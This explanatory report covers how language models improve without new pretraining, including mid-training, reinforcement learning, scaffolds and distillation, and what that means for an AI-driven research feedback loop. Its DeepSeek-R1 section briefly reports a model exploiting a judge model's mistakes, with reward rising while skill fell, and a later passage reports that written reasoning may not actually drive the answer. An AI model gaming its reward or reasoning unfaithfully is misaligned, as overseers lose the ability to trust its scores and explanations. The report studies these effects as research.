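# AI improvement without new pretraining runs, and whether it could sustain a software feedback loop

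## Pretraining, post-training and the software feedback loop

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which a computer repeatedly compares the model's output with a target and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For years, developers usually got a better model by training a larger one on more text, in a run lasting weeks or months. They still do this, but much of the improvement since 2024 has come from further work on existing models. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributing most of the gains in the company's Claude 3.6 and 3.7 models to the later phase of training.

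AI companies increasingly use AI systems in their own research. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each improvement could help produce the next. The speed of this feedback loop would depend partly on whether each improvement has to wait for another long training run.

### From raw text to a working agent

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and trains it to predict each token from the ones before. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in a little under two months, using 2,048 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The result, called a base model, has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict text, but it tends to continue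 a passage rather than do what a user asks.

Many developers then add a shorter stage called mid-training. The objective is still next-token prediction (*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, 2025), but the data shift towards code, mathematics and worked instructions. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports hearsay that the term came from an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. It has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working one, which is any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically longer than the fine-tuning after it and shorter than the pretraining before it. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues pretrained a fully open family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on 100 billion.

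A developer can also do this to another company's base model. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, started its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese firm Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long training phase on mostly code in sequences of 32,000 tokens, a shorter one on sequences of 256,000 tokens, and a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. Cursor calls this continued pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* distinguishes continued pretraining from mid-training, because developers doing continued pretraining don't try to preserve the original mix of data or the internal state of the training algorithm. The distinction matters little for timing, since both methods start from existing weights and skip the long pretraining run, so "mid-training" can cover both.

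Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In fine-tuning on examples, the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers. In preference training, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The task, the tools the model may use and the grader together make up an RL environment. When a program can check success, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against a set of tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), applied this method directly to the V3 base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational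 Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students.

People disagree somewhat about how post-training can improve a model so much while the base model stays the same. Interconnects argues that post-training mostly draws out behaviour the base model already contains. It compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, which most teams settle at the start of the year, and post-training to the later aerodynamic work, which can gain the best teams more than their next chassis does. A second round of post-training raised the evaluation average of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 with most of pretraining unchanged. Others reply that post-training teaches new skills. Interconnects grants that it can, but argues that this is much less efficient than drawing out existing behaviour. The dispute matters for headroom, the total improvement that developers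 can still get from one base model. If post-training only draws out existing behaviour, headroom must run out, and only a new base model can restore it. If post-training can also teach new skills efficiently enough, the limit is further off.

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, but a better scaffold or more inference compute can still improve the system. A scaffold is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, and the code that decides what happens after each output. It turns a model that only produces text into an agent that can open files, run a program, read the error message and try again. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the model, and more of it allows longer reasoning or more parallel attempts. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's exam score from 77.9% to 86.7% without further training by sampling several answers to each problem and taking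 the most common one.

### The software feedback loop

In a software feedback loop, better AI does more AI research, which yields better AI, while the stock of chips stays the same. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this could work. At present, human researchers, helped by AI tools, look for better model architectures, training methods, data and scaffolds. A developer with enough chips to train a frontier model also has enough to run many copies of it afterwards. Forethought estimated that there would probably be hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. If AI systems could do all of the research, the developer could assign a large share of these copies to it. Any improvement they found would let the same chips run more copies,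 or more capable ones, which would do the next round of research.

The software feedback loop could in principle run quickly because it doesn't require building chip factories. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

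A turn of the loop is complete only when a better model is doing research. If every improvement had to come through a new base model, no turn could be shorter than a pretraining run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable models, lists training times of 95 days for GPT-4, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3. At 90 days a run, a developer training one model after another would get about four generations a year, however many AI researchers it had and however fast they thought. The AI researchers would keep working during a run and could save up ideas for the next one, but they would be no more capable until the run finished.

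Pretraining runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers would do better to wait for improved algorithms and chips. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If each turn of the feedback loop needed a nine-month run, the loop would complete little more than one turn a year.

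New base models seem to arrive more slowly than the length of a pretraining run would allow. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that none of the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a fully retrained base. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* pointed out that GPT-5 had already broken a pattern in which each GPT was roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Still, developers partly choose how long a run lasts, and Forethought expects retraining to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

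### Routes that skip the long run

The alternative is to improve the model, or the system around it, without a new pretraining run. Some of these methods have very short cycles. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model on live use. The company collects billions of tokens from users' exchanges with the current version, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, and uses them to adjust the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites to catch regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

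Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, takes a few days at modest scale. So does fine-tuning on synthetic data, which is written by models rather than people. DeepSeek made six smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning existing ones on 800,000 examples, in two or three passes through the data.

Changing a scaffold requires testing but no training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The average coding task cost $0.44 with Cursor's agent and Composer 2.5, and $4.14 with Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. At those prices, testing a new scaffold on a hundred tasks would cost between $44 and $414.

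The table compares these routes with pretraining. DeepSeek and the Olmo team both assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and the figures marked "about" are the number of chips times hours times that price.

| Route | What changes | Time for one iteration | Cost of one iteration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run, for comparison | Weights, from scratch | Under two months (DeepSeek-V3); 89 to 95 days (GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B, Grok 3) | About $5.3 million (DeepSeek-V3) | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*; Epoch AI |
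| Mid-training | Weights | 1.5 days (Olmo 3 32B) | About $74,000 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning in environments | Weights | 5 hours (Composer, live use); 8 days (R1-Zero); 21 days (Olmo 3.1 Think) | $202,000 (R1-Zero); about $226,000 (Olmo 3.1 Think) | Jackson and colleagues; *DeepSeek-R1*; Ettinger and colleagues |
| Synthetic data and distillation | Weights | 2 days (Olmo 3 fine-tuning, partly on synthetic data) | $10,000 to create DeepSeek's fine-tuning data; about $74,000 for Olmo 3's four trial runs | *DeepSeek-R1*; Ettinger and colleagues |
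| Scaffolds | Surrounding code | As long as the edit and a test run take | About $44 to $414 per hundred test tasks | *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* |
| Inference compute | Only computation per use | None: the user changes a setting | Paid again at every use | *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* |

These figures mostly count the runs that worked. DeepSeek first tried its reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and the Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, but neither included that work in its figures. The Olmo models are also small, at 32 billion parameters, so a frontier developer's figures would be much higher in every row. The reinforcement learning row leaves out the work of building environments, which for a new kind of task may take longer than the training.

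Iterations also differ greatly in how much they improve the model. In Cursor's live comparison with users, real-time reinforcement learning made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues do not state how many five-hour cycles that took, but these gains are small next to R1-Zero's. A bigger improvement took Cursor about two months, from Composer 2 in March 2026 to Composer 2.5 on 18 May. Cursor built both on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and credits the gain to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. Two months is about as long as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining run, so a substantial upgrade may save less calendar time than one would expect from the five-hour cycles.

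### Skipping pretraining still takes chips

For R1, which it published in January 2025, DeepSeek counted 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data, about 5% of the 2.79 million it used to train V3. Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share of compute at the frontier. By outside estimates, xAI used nearly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, which it released in mid-2025. Improving a model without a new pretraining run can therefore still require a lot of compute. It may not save time either, since a reinforcement learning run that uses as many chip-hours as pretraining can take just as long unless the developer spreads it over more chips.

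Inference uses chips too. In the Artificial Analysis measurements, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 took 8.8 minutes per task at medium reasoning and 17.7 minutes at the maximum setting. The extra time matters little to a single user, but the extra compute is a serious problem in a feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips, because longer reasoning, reinforcement learning runs, research experiments and the AI systems doing the research all compete for the same machines. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the training-data company Mechanize, thinks this constraint is decisive. He told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that automating research effort is useful but by itself is "not going to drive this enormous capabilities progress". Tom Davidson of Forethought, who takes the loop much more seriously, agreed that limited compute is the strongest objection to it. Scaffolds and prompts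 are a partial exception because changing them takes little computation, and Forethought counts on such methods as one way around the shortage.

Whether the shortcut is good enough depends on three questions. How large are the gains from reinforcement learning, scaffolds, inference compute, synthetic data and distillation, and how fast have they come? Do the gains compound, with each one making the next easier and carrying over to a new base model, or does each use up part of a limited room for improvement? Could these methods sustain the software feedback loop with no new pretraining run and no additional chips?

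## How gains without pretraining are measured

Developers usually measure an improvement by testing the model before and after on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Ten points on a mathematics test may be a bigger advance than ten points on a general knowledge quiz, and a scaffold that helps with coding may not improve either score. Researchers therefore convert gains into a common unit, the extra pretraining compute that would have produced the same improvement. This works because, among similar models, more pretraining compute usually leads to higher scores.

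Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then improves it with some technique. Let C' be the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C'/C. If the improved model took 1 unit of compute to train and matches an unimproved model that took 5, the gain is 5. Effective compute is the compute actually used multiplied by this gain, so the improved model has an effective compute of 5 units. Companies use effective compute in their safety rules. For example, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a fourfold rise in effective compute on tests in risky domains was enough to require a full new safety assessment.

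Usually nobody has trained the model that would cost C', so researchers have to estimate it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, did so for an experiment on verifiers. A verifier is a model that rates many candidate solutions to a problem so that the system can submit the best one. The experimenters first trained a verifier only on whether each final answer was correct, and the system scored 52% on a mathematics benchmark. A system whose model had about 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72% with the same kind of verifier, so a 200-fold increase bought 20 points. The experimenters then had people check every step of the reasoning in the training solutions, which raised the smaller system's score by 8 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain from checking the steps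 is

C'/C = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The extra training used about 0.001% as much compute as pretraining. It also needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds each.

### The 2023 survey

Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas made this kind of estimate for a range of techniques in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. For each technique, they used results from a published paper, without running experiments of their own, and looked for a smaller model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a model of about 6 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain on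 those tests is more than 20. Where no smaller model won, the team accepted a near match as a rough estimate, or fitted a curve to the scores of the unimproved models and read C' off it.

The paper sorts the techniques into five types. The table gives the reported gains, along with the one-time compute each type needs for fine-tuning and the compute it needs at every use.

| Type | What the developer does | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining | Compute per use, compared with before |
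|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaches the model to use a browser, calculator or text database | More than 13 to more than 43 on the best benchmarks; none on some | About 0.01% to 3.3% | 1 to 1.1 times |
| Prompting | Adds solved examples to the input, or asks for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 to more than 26 on the best benchmarks; about 2 on others | None | About 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | Writes a program that directs the model's reasoning and retries | More than 10, from one usable comparison | None | About 80 to 100 times |
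| Choosing among solutions | Generates many answers and selects one | About 6 to more than 26 | About 0.001% to 0.45% | 1 to 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tunes on cleaner, richer or model-written data, or on human preferences | About 5 to more than 67 for most; more than 3,900 in one case | About 0.04% to 10% | Usually unchanged |

The figure of 3,900 comes from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and is based on how often human judges preferred the model's answers. Davidson and colleagues considered the figure too optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model to please such judges. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

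The opening line of Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a web summary with the same title as the paper, is only roughly right in reporting gains of 5 to 20 times at less than 1% of the cost. The summary later gives a typical range of 5 to 30, and eight of the 14 techniques with estimates in the paper exceed 20 on at least one benchmark. The cost claim holds for ten of the 14. Fine-tuning on a cleaned set of scientific papers, for example, took about 10% of pretraining compute. The claim also covers only one-time compute, leaving out all human labour and the cost of using the model, which rose as much as 200-fold.

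Measured gains may be too high. Researchers who invent a technique tend to test it where it works, and are more likely to compare it with a larger model if the comparison favors the technique. Davidson and colleagues first estimated a gain of about 9 for step-by-step reasoning, using Google's PaLM models on two sets of mathematics problems. They found that this was clearly inflated. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so the extra compute improved performance less than it should have, which made the technique look better by comparison. When they repeated the estimate with better-trained models on eight different benchmarks, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of them. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless.

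### The gain from reasoning models

The survey came out before reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in late 2024. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from these models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a benchmark to their pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, probably the model OpenAI built o1 from. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 9.

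Ho and Berg repeated this for other OpenAI models, for two sets of competition mathematics problems, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they treated as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The estimates ran from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Gains that large seem to be rare. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, who described improvements of about 1.2 times as frequent, and improvements of about 10 times as occasional.

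Part of the gain comes from inference compute rather than training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could measure the two contributions separately, and found them about equal. For a total gain of 10, each contributes a factor of about three. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text, and the gain doesn't account for this extra output.

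The estimate also leaves out other improvements in pretraining between one GPT model and the next, which Ho and Berg thought could make the gain from reasoning look too small. The pairing of models is partly guesswork, since OpenAI may have built its later reasoning model o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. DeepSeek's models provided too few data points to fit a curve. According to Ho and Berg, DeepSeek had also trained the base model, V3, partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already contained some of the improvement they wanted to measure.

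About 10% of the benchmarks tested showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, where reinforcement learning works best, so an average over them probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

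### How fast the gains come each year

Two estimates of the yearly rate are in wide use, and neither is a measurement of post-training. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of frontier models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for more training compute, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for post-training enhancements. Anthropic gave references for the first two factors but called the third an "informal estimate" and did not explain it further. The period also ends before reasoning models. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic tracked post-training progress by elapsed time, with a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements, because it had no metric for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an example in which threefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency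 make a ninefold rise, but only to explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean.

Anson Ho made a broader estimate in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). He guessed that software progress in training, which covers better algorithms and data and includes post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This was a rough judgement informed by two sets of figures. Earlier estimates he had collected, most of them mainly about pretraining, had central values between 3x and 20x a year. He also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute, on a general knowledge benchmark, and got 2x to 5x a year.

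Ho's estimate adds very little support for Anthropic's figure. Dividing Ho's 10 by the commonly cited pretraining rate of 3 leaves a little over 3 for post-training, which is close to Anthropic's figure, but the estimates of pretraining progress are uncertain and several already include some post-training gains.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate. It estimates that, with post-training included, the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. Developers who are catching up can copy the leaders' methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models, so this rate may be well above how fast the best models improve.

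Measuring a trend for post-training properly would require the post-training compute, capability and release date of many models. Companies publish little about post-training compute, and Ho concluded that the public data could not support a reliable growth rate. Earlier, two researchers working with SaferAI, which does quantitative risk assessment of frontier models, had extended the 2023 survey to forecast how much more dangerous a model could become as other people enhanced it after its weights were released or stolen. They described their yearly rates as very rough and their main finding as a lack of data, and they called for experiments, above all on how well different enhancements combine.

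### Where the measure misleads

Much of the uncertainty comes from the compute-equivalent gain itself, which depends on how much the benchmark responds to pretraining as well as on how good the technique is. In the verifier example, 200 times the compute raised the score by 20 points, so a technique that added 8 points had a gain of 8. If the same compute had added only 4 points, the same technique would have had a gain of 200^(8/4), or 40,000. Something like this happened with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text. When Minerva also submitted the most common of many answers, as R1-Zero did, the curve-fitting method gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark and 6 on another. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausible. For many agent tasks the gain doesn't exist, because no amount of pretraining lets a model without a scaffold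 open a file or run a program.

Even a sound estimate applies only to the benchmark it came from. A calculator with a gain of 5 helps only with arithmetic, whereas five times more pretraining would improve a model at nearly everything. For large gains, C' may also correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

The measure also does not include the compute used for inference, which matters a great deal for a software feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips. The original verifier method had a gain of more than 26, but it used about 200 times as much compute for each answer. A developer who could run 200,000 AI researchers without it could run only about 1,000 with it. This is a good trade if the research needs a few very good answers, but not if it needs many ordinary ones.

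Distillation causes a different error. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of the training compute. This looks like a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it normally cannot produce a model better than the best existing one. Yearly estimates that include distilled models therefore overstate how fast the frontier would advance without new pretraining runs.

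Gains from different techniques don't simply multiply when the techniques are combined. If they did, four techniques that were each worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would together be worth a 10,000-fold increase, which is implausible. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when several techniques serve the same task, but found too few studies that tested techniques both separately and together to check this. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, added six techniques one after another to the same model. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six techniques lowered it slightly.

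Finally, the gain from a technique can vary with scale, which a single number doesn't show. Step-by-step reasoning helped larger models more than smaller ones, and the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Some pretraining methods also help more at larger scales. In small experiments that Ho describes, the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Most of the 2023 estimates come from models of GPT-3's size or smaller, so the same techniques could produce larger or smaller gains on current frontier models.

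## Reinforcement learning on a fixed base model

A compute-equivalent gain measures the size of an improvement but not its source. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds new abilities or mostly makes a model reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally. The answer largely determines how much room a base model has to improve.

### How the training works

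The training repeats a short cycle. A developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer and collects several attempts. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities. A program grades each attempt, usually with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it can learn only from its own attempts.

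How strongly the algorithm adjusts the model depends on whether an attempt was better than usual. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, judges this by training a second model of about the same size to predict the reward. This takes a lot of memory and computation, and the prediction is hard when the grade arrives only after thousands of tokens. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and compares each attempt with others at the same problem. DeepSeek later used GRPO for R1 and, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, in V3's post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per problem than they use with other methods, because an attempt's score depends entirely on its group.

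If the attempts at one problem earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that the model attempts a problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The update raises the probability of an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the number.

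| Right attempts out of four | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A correct attempt is reinforced most strongly when correct attempts are rare. For example, a single success in 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.87. But if every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Hard problems are therefore useful only if the model sometimes solves them by luck.

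In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek also limited how much the model could change at a time. A correct attempt earned no further credit in an update once it had become 11 times as probable as before. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could still end up far from where it started.

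### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero is the clearest public case of this training because DeepSeek published the base model as well as the method. DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning on examples because it suspected that human-written solutions might limit the model's exploration. It used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separate marked sections. The reward was the sum of a grade for correctness and a grade for following this format. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

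*DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3-Base had already seen a lot of mathematics and code in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, along with some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add model-written text to pretraining. This seems to conflict with Ho and Berg's account, in which V3 trained partly on the outputs of an early R1. The two accounts could both be true if those outputs were used only in V3's post-training, which R1-Zero skipped.

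Besides its jump on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), R1-Zero improved on MATH, another set of competition problems. Its accuracy at the hardest of five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy at the easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there. R1-Zero's other published scores can be compared with those of V3, which DeepSeek had post-trained from the same base model as an ordinary assistant.

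| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs in real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot, editing code | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IFEval, following format instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

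R1-Zero did much better than V3 on the kinds of problem it had practised. Its training included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, which probably explains much of its gain on GPQA. It did no better than V3 at fixing bugs in real software, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because grading each attempt took too long. It was far worse at editing code and following instructions, and it mixed Chinese and English within a single answer, so a developer could not have shipped it as a general assistant.

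DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of R1-Zero's answers, which people and V3 had rewritten to be more readable, and then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced by the model from the first two stages. The final stage was a shorter reinforcement learning run of 1,700 steps, the last 400 of which added rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek kept that part short because a model trained for too long on another model's judgements learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one run, the reward kept rising while programming performance fell.

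The model's score after only the first fine-tuning stage, 59.0% on AIME, is more informative than its final scores. The few thousand examples used in that stage can't contain much mathematics that V3-Base had not already seen in pretraining. They probably taught it to use what it knew, by reasoning at length and checking its work. Some of the gain over V3-Base's 15.6% may come simply from producing well-formed answers, which base models often fail to do.

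### Longer answers

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not explicitly reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents these changes as reflection that the model developed on its own. However, one sharp rise in both answer length and scores occurred because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

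Longer reasoning also isn't necessarily better reasoning, because the grader checks only the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this by cutting a model's written reasoning short at various points and measuring how much its predicted answer changed. If the answer hardly changes, the text after the cut had little effect on it. The paper also tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the written steps affect the answer or to make them checkable, and it tries adding rewards for both properties.

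### What the run cost

DeepSeek put the total cost of R1, including R1-Zero, at $294,000 when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper. That figure excludes the cost of the base model, V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained. Outside estimates of V3's cost run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, far above DeepSeek's own figure, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The $294,000 is still the relevant figure for improvement without new pretraining, since a developer who already has the base model does not pay for it again.

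### The case that training only sharpens

In explaining its results, DeepSeek describes reasoning strategies that emerged through reinforcement learning, but it also says that V3-Base could already generate plausible solutions, from which the training could pick out the good ones. An average score can't show which matters more. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and the trained model solves it in 50%, the average score rises fifty-fold, but a user who tried the base model 256 times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one right answer.

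Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary average score, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring everything the model can do, however rarely. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning made its model's most common answer right more often but did not raise pass@k. The paper suggested that training had made good answers more frequent rather than improving the model's "fundamental capabilities".

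Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did much better when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

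They also ran the training themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it at several points. The table shows its results on the 2,000 competition problems in the training set and on 821 held-out problems of the same kind.

| Steps of training | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
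| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The average score on held-out problems almost tripled, while the share that the model could solve at all fell slightly. Results on individual problems were similar. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

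The weak point of pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with many attempts could get some right by chance. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. On 25 very hard questions from a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. On the AIME, the base model had sound solutions to 5 of 6 problems and the trained model to 4, but six problems are too few to show much. The programming results are better evidence, because code that passes a full set of tests is almost never a lucky guess.

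The claim that training narrows the set of problems a model can solve seems less well supported than the claim that it fails to widen that set. Yue and colleagues also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested the resulting models on 500 MATH problems. At 256 attempts, all six beat the base model, by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. That is a difference of one to six problems, and the base model's score of 96.2% left little room for improvement. Across the experiments, pass@1 rose a lot and pass@256 barely moved.

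The small amount of information in RL feedback supports the same view. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn roughly 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A right-or-wrong grade provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, which may be 10,000 tokens long. On these figures, the correctness grades in R1-Zero's run provided at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, compared with roughly 44 trillion bits in V3's pretraining. It is hard to see how so little feedback could have taught the model much mathematics that it didn't already know.

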